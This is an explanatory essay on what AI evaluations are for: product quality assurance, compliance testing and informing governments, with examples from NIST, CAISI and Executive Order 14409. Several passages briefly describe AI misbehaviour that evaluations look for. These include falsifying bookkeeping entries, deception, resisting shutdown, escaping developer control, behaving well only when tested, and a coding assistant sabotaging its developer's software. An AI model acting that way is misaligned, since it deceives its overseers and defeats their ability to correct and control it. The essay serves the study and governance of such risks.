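# What AI model evaluations are for: quality assurance, regulatory compliance and informing government

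## What an AI evaluation is and who uses the result

An AI evaluation is a structured test or study of how an AI model or system behaves, done to inform a decision. A software company tests a support chatbot before customers see it. A developer tests a model because a law requires it to, and sends the regulator the results. A government laboratory tests a new model to find out whether it could help someone break into a power company's network. All three call this work evaluation and may use the same questions, but they need the answers for different purposes. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, so that people can decide how to use them.

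### The basic terms

A model is the trained network itself, a program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output. A system is the model together with the tools, safeguards and interface through which people use it. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface to make a chatbot. A test of that chatbot measures the filters as well as the model, and the bare model may answer the same questions quite differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that evaluators specify exactly what they tested: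 the model's name and version, the tools it could use, its settings, and how many queries or how much text it had to work with.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the evaluator elicits its best performance. A typical example is a set of hacking exercises. A propensity evaluation, also known as an alignment evaluation, measures what a model tends to do. An evaluator might give the model a bookkeeping job with an easy opportunity to falsify an entry, and count how often it does so. A model could be very good at falsifying accounts but never do it, so you can infer little about one kind of score from the other.

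Capability scores depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task under a vague instruction may solve it once the evaluator rewrites the instruction or allows more time for reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to split the test items into three sets: two to five items for first trials, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the score they report. If evaluators tune and report on the same items, the score may not hold for other items. The guidance adds that evaluators need not aim for the highest possible score. Someone who wants to know how a model performs in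 ordinary use should elicit the performance that ordinary users would get.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which evaluators compare models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likens it to an in-class exam and gives as examples GPQA and WMDP, which evaluators use to test chatbots' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Benchmarks are convenient, but a model that saw the questions during training will score too high. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance on benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every objective. A benchmark of dangerous knowledge cannot show whether the knowledge would help anybody, since a malicious user might find the same facts online. To test that, evaluators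 run an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with and without the model.

Red-teaming is an adversarial search for ways to make a model or system fail or cause harm. For example, a tester might spend days rephrasing a forbidden request until a chatbot answers it. The right method depends on the aim. Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI* that red-teaming to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who can use the system as they like, while specialists following a set protocol may be better for checking a particular safeguard.

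A threshold is a level of measured capability or risk that requires a stated action. For example, a developer may promise to add safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bogen advises evaluators to decide before running a test what result would worry them.

### Who uses the results

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes six groups that produce evaluation results or act on them: model providers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. These groups have access to very different information. Providers have their internal red-teaming results and commercial figures as well as the public scores. Consumers have leaderboards, news reports and their own experience, and they use scores as a stand-in for abilities they cannot measure themselves. In this account, regulators work from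 public leaderboards, technical reports, audits and incident reports, with no direct view of what a provider's models can do. Funders move capital toward high scorers, which gives providers a further reason to chase high scores.

Several government bodies now run their own tests, and they do not fit neatly into any of the six groups. One is the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026). In a March overview, NIST (2026) listed the centre's tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics separately from its national security evaluations, which look for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could be used for harm as well as for legitimate purposes.

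Most AI testing still serves model developers and product teams. *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that proposes a method for studying AI in use, argues that evaluation also has to reach the institutions closest to deployment.

Regulators also require evaluations, but they don't always specify how to do them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes US agencies that explain why they require evaluation but leave the method largely to industry. With so many possible readers, a score reported without context is easy to misuse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, its audience, the decision it informs and the uses to avoid.

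### Two maps of purpose

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists three purposes of AI evaluation in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024): to improve an organisation's internal processes and governance, to assure outsiders that a system is trustworthy, and to validate claims of trustworthiness.

NTIA also distinguishes checking a developer's claims from testing against independent criteria. Suppose a company advertises a CV-screening tool as 95% accurate. An evaluator checking that claim tests whether the tool reaches 95% under the conditions the company stated. The answer is close to a yes or no, and US consumer protection law already offers remedies for false claims. An evaluator using independent criteria might test whether the tool discriminates unlawfully between applicants, even if the company made no claim about that. This can uncover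 more, but somebody has to choose and defend the criteria, and NTIA expects the need for evaluations to outpace the development of agreed standards.

Burden and colleagues sort evaluations by who runs them and why. Researchers want scientific insight. Deployers want to know whether a system is ready to sell, what to charge for it, and how much it could put their reputation at risk. Regulators want guarantees and information about safety, ethics, risks to society and legal compliance. The motives are comparison (which system suits the job best), understanding (why a system behaves as it does) and assurance (under what conditions it works reliably, or how bad its behaviour can get).

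Evaluations with different purposes tend to use different methods. Benchmarking, which made up 57% of the papers in the survey, is mostly used for comparison and usually produces an average. Red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, which made up about 10%, are used for assurance or understanding and often focus on extreme cases. The papers were chosen partly for variety, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field.

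Evaluations with different purposes sometimes share a name. Developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses run them to see whether the system can automate a task. Burden and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the EU AI Act, which uses "evaluation" both for measuring a general-purpose model's capabilities to decide whether extra duties apply to its developer, and for looking for risks, which is one of those duties.

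Neither map has a separate category for a government that wants to know what a new model can do but has no claim to check or rule to enforce. The closest item on NTIA's list is assurance to outsiders, though such a government may be looking for bad news. Burden and colleagues group guarantees and information together among the things regulators want. Yet the use of evaluations to inform governments has grown since 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing models for extreme risks, meaning very large-scale harm such as mass casualties. It helps to distinguish this use from quality assurance, which is testing to make a product work reliably and show users that it does, and from compliance evaluation, which is testing to show that a developer has met a legal or formal requirement.

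### Fifty hacking tasks

An invented example shows how much the purposes can differ. An evaluator gives a model 50 hacking tasks, each a small simulated network with a hidden file to find, and runs each task ten times. The model solves 18 tasks every time, 24 half the time, and 8 never.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 300 of 500 attempts | 60% |
| Tasks solved every time | 18 of 50 tasks | 36% |
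| Tasks solved at least once | 42 of 50 tasks | 84% |

All three figures are correct, but the average leaves out the most. Another model that always solved 30 of the tasks and never solved the other 20 would also average 60%, and its users could learn which tasks not to give it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that developers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools, can target a fixed set of failures but not failures that change from run to run.

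Suppose a product team wants to sell the model as a tool for customers to test their own networks. Customers expect the same result each time they run it, but on 24 of the tasks the tool sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The team therefore wants the 36% figure, measured on the finished system with its safeguards on and with instructions written the way customers write them. The team would be wise to run more than ten tries per task before advertising the figure, because a task that the model solves nine times in ten on average still has about a 35% chance of ten successes in ten tries.

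A security agency that asks what an attacker could do has reason to start from the 84%. An attacker who can easily try again needs only one success, and if each try has an even chance of working, all ten will fail only about once in a thousand times. The agency also wants the model tested without its safeguards, because an attacker may get around refusals that the test would otherwise count as inability. Even 84% could be too low. A model that can solve a task one time in a hundred will fail all ten tries about 90% of the time, so a patient attacker may be able to use it to solve some of the 8 unsolved tasks. But the 84% is a good guide only if failed attempts do the attacker little harm. Where one failed break-in alerts the defenders, the agency would care more about reliability.

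A regulator deciding whether a developer has complied wants whichever measure the rule fixed in advance. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of these tasks. If "solves" means every time, the model scores 36% and needs no extra safeguards, but if it means on average, or at least once, the safeguards are required. If the rule left the word undefined, the developer would have a reason to pick the 36%. The fixed measure may be the wrong one for a customer or a security agency, but the developer and the regulator both know beforehand what it requires.

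Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The network also asks evaluators to explain why having safeguards on or off suits the objective of the test.

Real models show the same gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times each. They measured consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaging over the tasks. This gives 1 for a task that a model always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. The invented hacking model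 would score 0.52, since 26 of its 50 tasks count as 1 and the other 24 as 0.

Consistency was low in all the real models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Over the two years, accuracy improved but overall reliability rose only slightly. That score covers consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well a model's confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base. Still, a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have overestimated how much more dependable these models had become.

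One set of runs can yield all three percentages, but the product team and the security agency also disagree about safeguards, instructions and the number of tries, so meeting both their needs means running different tests. Each test takes computing power and expert time. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) accept that one evaluation may serve several purposes, but find that the design priorities often conflict, because developers improving a model want speed and diagnostic detail, while those deciding whether to deploy it need caution and wide coverage of rare failures. Somebody therefore has to choose, and the dispute is over which purpose should shape the tests and what is lost when one displaces another.

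## The case for evaluation as quality assurance

Supporters of quality assurance start from what usually goes wrong when people use AI. For example, a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not give, or a summarising tool leaves out the one important date in a letter. Nobody keeps a full count of AI failures, so the claim that most are this ordinary rests on partial evidence. Some comes from Princeton University researchers, who had a language model check complete transcripts of AI agents doing simulated customer-service work. Across all the models, the most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund. The benchmark covered only customer service, so the finding does not show how common such failures are compared with extreme ones, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But a shop could use the finding to decide what to fix first, which it could not have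 done with the accuracy scores.

Only those who build and run the system can fix such failures. A shop can correct the policy document that its chatbot reads or have a clerk approve large refunds, and the developer can retrain the model, but a government laboratory can do none of these things. However, the developer and the shop each have only part of the knowledge needed for a good test. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) points out that a developer has deep insight into the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. In quality assurance, much of the testing therefore falls to the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use.

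Useful tests are also specific to a particular use. *EuroExec* (2026) tested frontier models on the kind of decisions European executives face and had experts assess the answers. Even on the easiest tasks, the best models' solve rates were barely above 50%, far below those of qualified human experts. The best model overall, Anthropic's Fable 5, ranked second on the hardest tasks. A company could not have predicted either result from the same models' scores in mathematics or programming.

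### The working loop

A hypothetical furniture shop wants a chatbot to handle refunds. Its team first writes down the intended use, which is to answer refund questions in English and German, approve refunds of up to €100, and pass everything else to a clerk. Verification checks whether the chatbot meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of the intended use. The chatbot could meet its specification and still fail validation, because most of the customers who write in want to know where their order is. Validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, so the model's developer cannot do it alone.

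Next the team chooses the properties that matter and a measure for each, such as the share of refund decisions that match the shop's policy and the share of conversations that need a clerk. Errors also differ in severity. The Princeton researchers contrast an agent that returns a result in the wrong format with one that deletes a company's database. An average score counts both as equal failures. They add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but unfit to work alone. The shop's chatbot will work alone on small refunds, so the team decides in advance to launch only if it is confident that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong.

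The team then tests the whole system, including the policy documents, the payment software and the handover to clerks, on 600 realistic conversations, because parts that work well separately may behave differently when people use them together. The shop's picture of its chatbot also depends on who tests and rates it. NIST (2025) ran a pilot in which 51 red-teamers and 19 ordinary users tested seven AI applications, and experts annotated the conversations. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports how far the groups disagreed. For one application, the ordinary users perceived more risk of invalid output than the experts observed, 5.00 against 3.58 on a ten-point scale. For another, the experts rated that risk at 3.52 and the red-teamers at 2.24.

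Suppose the chatbot gets 18 of the 600 refund decisions wrong, or 3%. The team reads the transcripts and traces eleven errors to an outdated policy document, five to a currency conversion and only two to the model's reasoning. With only the score, the shop might have paid for a better model, even though replacing the document would remove most of the errors.

After the repairs, the team tests the chatbot on new conversations, because the old ones would mostly show that the team had fixed those particular cases. Suppose the chatbot now makes no mistakes in 600 decisions. Its true error rate could still be about 0.5%, because a system with that rate gets through 600 independent decisions without an error about one time in twenty (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That rate is below the 1% limit, so the shop launches the chatbot. At 10,000 decisions a month, a 0.5% error rate would mean 50 wrong refunds, so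 the shop still needs somebody to handle complaints.

Monitoring continues for as long as the chatbot runs. The supplier may update the model, the shop may change its policy, and customers will ask things that nobody put in the test. NIST regards evaluation results in general as time-bound, especially those for AI. When monitoring reveals a new kind of error, the team goes back to looking for causes.

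A chatbot that passes every test may still not be worth buying. Ho and colleagues argue that benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits all lack a comparison group, so they cannot show what effects a system has. A diagnostic tool may identify the right patients without improving their health, for example because doctors ignore its advice. Ho and colleagues recommend pilots and randomised trials. A shop could randomly assign half its customers to the chatbot and the rest to clerks, then compare costs and complaints.

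### What the standards ask for

Published standards describe this loop in general terms and leave the choice of tests to the organisation. US officials call the work TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In the outline that NIST published in 2025, evaluation includes testing, which follows a strict and repeatable procedure, and other methods such as user interviews. NIST plans to offer the finished text to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, where NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor.

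The outline avoids technical requirements because the field is changing too fast for them. TechNet (2025), a network of technology chief executives, welcomed a framework that helps practitioners design their own tests rather than one that prescribes methods. This freedom suits practitioners with unusual needs, but two suppliers can both follow the standard and produce results that a buyer cannot compare. Progress has also been slow. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the project's first draft, released in July 2026, was about documentation.

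NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released as a draft in August, offers more practical guidance. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment from their own objectives. The assessment puts a system through a series of "events" and collects data on each concept the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, recommends the framework to managers who have relied on checklists.

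NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmarks is narrower, and covers three groups of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. For the analysis, another NIST publication offers statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely, and illustrates them with 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. A buyer choosing between two AI models needs that estimate because a two-point lead may be due to chance.

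ISO and IEC already have several AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, which is the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. A company can be certified to it, but the certificate covers the company's management and does not cover the accuracy of a particular product. ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, lists quality characteristics for AI systems, such as robustness and user controllability, from which a team can choose what to measure. A 2025 specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI. None of these documents sets a pass mark, so a shop still has to choose its own threshold, such as 1%.

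### What benchmark scores hide

Teams with little money often start from public benchmarks, but supporters of quality assurance have good evidence that these are a poor guide to everyday reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers gave them to 18 models several times.

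The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family of variants at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but their results were inconsistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on perception than on text.

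These figures overstate how often models fail at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and kept those where a failure would look absurd. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the exam over six months. But small error rates compound in automated work. If each step of a 20-step task independently succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

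The wording of the questions also matters. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rephrased the questions in six benchmarks and compared models' answers to the two versions. The table gives the median share of questions that models answered correctly on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
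| BFCL (calling software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |

The published score can overstate or understate a model's ability. On the school mathematics problems, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had first answered correctly. It also solved 64% of the questions it had first got wrong when they were worded another way. The shop's customers will not phrase their complaints like benchmark questions, so the shop has more reason to care about the column for every wording.

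Both studies concern reliability. A more basic question is validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A test can fall short on validity because its answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The sample included only text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the share may differ elsewhere in the exam. A model that answers any of those 16 correctly is marked wrong. The Princeton researchers found that such errors especially distort measures of whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, because an agent that is confident and correct then looks overconfident.

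A benchmark can also have sound questions in the wrong proportions. If most of the questions are easy, two models may score alike even though they differ widely on the hard questions that a buyer cares about. If a benchmark has few questions at some level of difficulty, a model can improve greatly at that level while its score barely changes. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) analysed 25 popular benchmarks from seven domains and found that both problems were common.

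One public remedy is a testing service that keeps its questions secret. The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July 2026, runs models on data that their developers have never seen and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. An organisation can contribute its own data and task and learn how leading models perform on them, without making the data public. This is close to what quality assurance requires. The programme is still tiny, having opened with three tests and results from a single model, and Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that it will begin with image analysis. Keeping the data secret prevents models from being trained on the questions, but it doesn't correct wrong answer keys, and each contributor still has to choose a task that resembles the real work.

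### Assurance by outsiders

A developer that tests its own product has an interest in the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance process for outsiders to follow, which it distinguishes from an audit. An audit usually checks a system's outcomes after deployment and looks for breaches. Assurance also examines how the system is built, can start before coding begins, and aims to improve the system.

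In the prototype, an assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects the data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the process and outcome at each stage of the work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Finally, the assessor gives an overall rating, which can be that they did not get enough access to judge.

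Kim and colleagues tried this on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. One said the project began because management was eager to show it was doing something with AI. Another said the team had built something "no one was asking for". The intended users responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it. The second system was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, where the researchers interviewed seven people. One staff member who was supposed to use it wanted to know how it affected people later in the process but had no way to find out.

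A benchmark would have found neither problem. But the trials were small, run by the designers of the process, and partly funded by PwC, which sells assurance. The researchers relied on interviews and did not collect the systems' data or performance figures. The trials suggest that an outsider can find problems by asking the right people. Longer studies, which the researchers call for, are needed to show whether organisations then build better systems.

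### Governments as promoters and buyers

Several governments promote testing because they hope people will buy and use AI they can trust. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave its information technology laboratory the goals of strengthening trust in AI, speeding up its adoption and expanding American dominance.

Singapore's government released AI Verify in 2022, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can voluntarily use to check their systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. In 2025 the foundation that maintains the toolkit ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Two of its lessons were that teams should not expect to find suitable test data ready-made, and that they may need to check the intermediate steps of an application as well as its final output. Both lessons apply to the furniture shop,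 where most of the errors came from a document that the chatbot consulted at an intermediate step.

The UK government wants private firms to sell this kind of work. In a 2025 roadmap, it counted more than 500 companies that already offered AI assurance in some form. It planned to bring interested parties together to develop professional standards for assurance, and to set up an £11 million innovation fund. It also identified obstacles, including the difficulty of getting information from developers and the uneven quality of assurance services. Buyers who cannot assess an AI system themselves may also struggle to tell which assurance firms are reliable.

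Governments can do more as customers, because a buyer can write testing into the contract. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI platform whose terms forbade any "test or review" of it. The school got the restrictions removed at the last minute. A US federal agency would have started from a stronger position, because memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 require agencies' contracts to leave them free to test. The memos also require agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in conditions that reflect real use, have an independent reviewer inside the agency examine the impact assessment, and monitor the system afterwards.

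These duties rest on executive guidance, so a later administration can withdraw them. A duty to measure may also change less than its drafters hoped. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to set goals and report on them, but Ho and colleagues cite critics who found that agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. The Social Security Administration's recent plan sets a target of 215 days for processing disability claims and relies heavily on automation to reduce the backlog, but it includes almost nothing about how the agency will measure the automated tools' accuracy.

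The US military works under a stricter law when it buys major weapons. A programme cannot move to full-rate production until it has gone through operational testing, in which ordinary service members use the equipment in realistic conditions. A separate Pentagon office oversees these tests and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, though the secretary cut its staff by about half in 2025. The law assumes that a product stays the same once it has passed, but a supplier may update an AI model every few weeks, so a military buyer needs the right to repeat the acceptance test after each change.

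### Who pays to protect third parties

Critics of relying on quality assurance object that customers pay only for what benefits them. The furniture shop will pay for fewer wrong refunds, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model would help a stranger write malware, because the victims would be other people. Economists call such harms externalities, and markets tend to spend too little on preventing them. Housing applicants are in a similar position, since they have no contract with the supplier of the tool that ranks them and cannot take their business elsewhere.

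Even for ordinary harms, the incentive looks weak. One of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers conclude that the incentives for it do not yet exist.

Defenders of quality assurance reply that the law can give companies a financial reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. If those people can sue, their losses become a cost to the company, and tests that prevent injuries save it money. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation whether or not they bought it, and they don't have to prove that the maker was at fault. Insurers can also encourage testing by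 charging less for a tested system or refusing to cover an untested one. American boiler insurers set a precedent in the nineteenth century by sending engineers to inspect the boilers they covered.

The reply works best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for somebody to pay for. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they have few such records for new kinds of AI failure. Some would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from business liability policies. Companies without cover for this harm can't get a discount on it by testing.

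Liability is an even weaker incentive to prevent very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth €10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most €10 million. Liability alone would not justify spending more than that on tests and safeguards, even if they eliminated the risk. Compulsory insurance would justify spending more, but only to the extent that insurers could pay for the damage.

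## The case for evaluation as information for government

If criminals used a model to shut down a country's hospitals, most of the loss would fall on patients and the state, who had no part in the sale of the model. Supporters of testing models for governments argue that a government therefore needs to know early what a new model can do, even if the developer has broken no rule and customers are happy. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws is a good product, but the people who run hospital networks still need to know that it exists.

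Early knowledge matters because defence is often slower than attack. Suppose a utility needs six months to replace vulnerable equipment. A new model's safeguards keep attackers from using it, but four months after its release another company releases an equally able model without safeguards. The utility will be exposed for two months if it learns of the danger on the day the first model is released, but will be ready in time if it learns two months earlier.

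States also hold knowledge that developers lack. A company's chemists can compare a model's answers with textbooks but not with a classified weapons programme, and they may not know which step a particular terrorist group has failed to master. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that working out how a capability could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods and threat actors.

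This argument holds even if developers are honest, because a developer that reported everything it found still could not patch a government's computers or order a power company to prepare.

### The 2023 proposal

The best-known early statement of the case is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. It addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political disruption, such as a war between states. Developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language, but very few tests looked for risks this large. The paper left out harm from models that do important tasks badly, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness were best suited to that. The evaluations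 it proposed would supplement quality assurance.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted both capability and alignment evaluations for risks of extreme harm. Their paper lists nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including hacking, deception, helping to build weapons, and escaping the developer's control to run copies of the model elsewhere. The alignment evaluations would test for behaviour such as resisting shutdown.

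They combined the two in a rule that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or it was badly aligned. Releasing such a model would then require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment. They expected the evidence of alignment to be harder to get, because it has to hold across many settings. For example, a model may state that it does not mind being shut down but still try to prevent it when it has a real chance.

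The results would inform responsible training, responsible deployment, security and transparency. Before a large training run, the developer would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs. It would test again at intervals during the run, and delay or pause training if the results were bad enough. Before deployment, the results would help the developer decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. The developer would release the model gradually and keep testing it afterwards, because users find new ways to use a model. The paper applies the same precautions to models that a company uses only internally, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into its own developer's software. For security, the developer would isolate risky models from other systems and require two people to authorise any change.

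Transparency is the use that serves governments most directly. Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to consider four kinds of reporting.

| What developers would share | With whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of worrying test results | Other developers, third parties or regulators | Helping others avoid training risky models, and holding developers accountable |
| Risk assessments before deployment, with test results and the reasons for thinking the release safe | Auditors, outside researchers, regulators or the public | Inviting criticism before release |
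| Scientific reports | Researchers | Encouraging further study, especially of alignment |
| Demonstrations of worrying behaviour, such as videos | Policymakers, the public or company leaders | Keeping them informed about risks |

The paper argues that developers should not publish everything. A test result could show a hostile government that a new kind of weapon was feasible, and the paper repeats the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Results could also show competitors that they were falling behind, which might lead them to skimp on safety. The paper therefore suggests that developers could tell each other when a model has passed a high threshold and hold back the details until deployment. These concerns are a reason to report results confidentially to a government rather than publish them, though a government that learns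 of a new offensive capability may also decide to use it.

The paper acknowledges several limits to evaluation. Harm depends on the world outside the model, including tools that do not exist yet, and testers cannot foresee every route to it. Models can have abilities nobody has elicited. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones would give no warning. The paper also notes a shortage of outside evaluators and a danger that people will trust good results too much.

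Because of these limits, evaluations give better evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the government knows the model can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to make it succeed.

Shevlane and colleagues' proposals also went beyond informing governments. They suggested that policymakers set up formal reporting on dangerous capabilities and invest in outside evaluation, but also require external audits and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. The US federal government took up reporting and testing but left release decisions to developers.

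### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government but did not require any model to reach a particular score. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Some states have since passed reporting laws.

The voluntary arrangements remained in place. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Commerce Department's testing centre announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that they did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier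 developer.

The centre, by then called CAISI, later renegotiated these agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers do not need to pass these evaluations. NIST describes the aims as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI.

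The voluntary agreements have so far outlasted the legal duty, which a new president ended by executive order. But they cover only the companies that choose to sign them.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, four weeks after the new agreements, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which made early testing more formal. Section 3 gave three parts of the government 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The three were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.

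The first task was to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Classifying the tests keeps the questions out of training data and means they can draw on what the NSA knows about real attacks. But developers may not know how close their models are to the threshold, although the order lets agencies share assessments with them "as appropriate".

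The benchmarks cover only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still examine the model under its own agreements, because its national security tests include biology and chemistry.

The voluntary framework, which the government has not published, was to offer developers three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
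- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. The government can learn what the model does and then help get it to defenders, such as companies that run power grids, before attackers have it. Another section of the order set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, which can use test results about hacking as it coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

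Thirty days is short for a thorough evaluation. In 2024, UK AISI estimated that automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If these raised concerns, closer testing by hand would take another week or two, and full expert red-teaming and studies with human participants could take several more weeks. Evaluators who ran every stage in sequence could easily run out of time on the models that worried them most.

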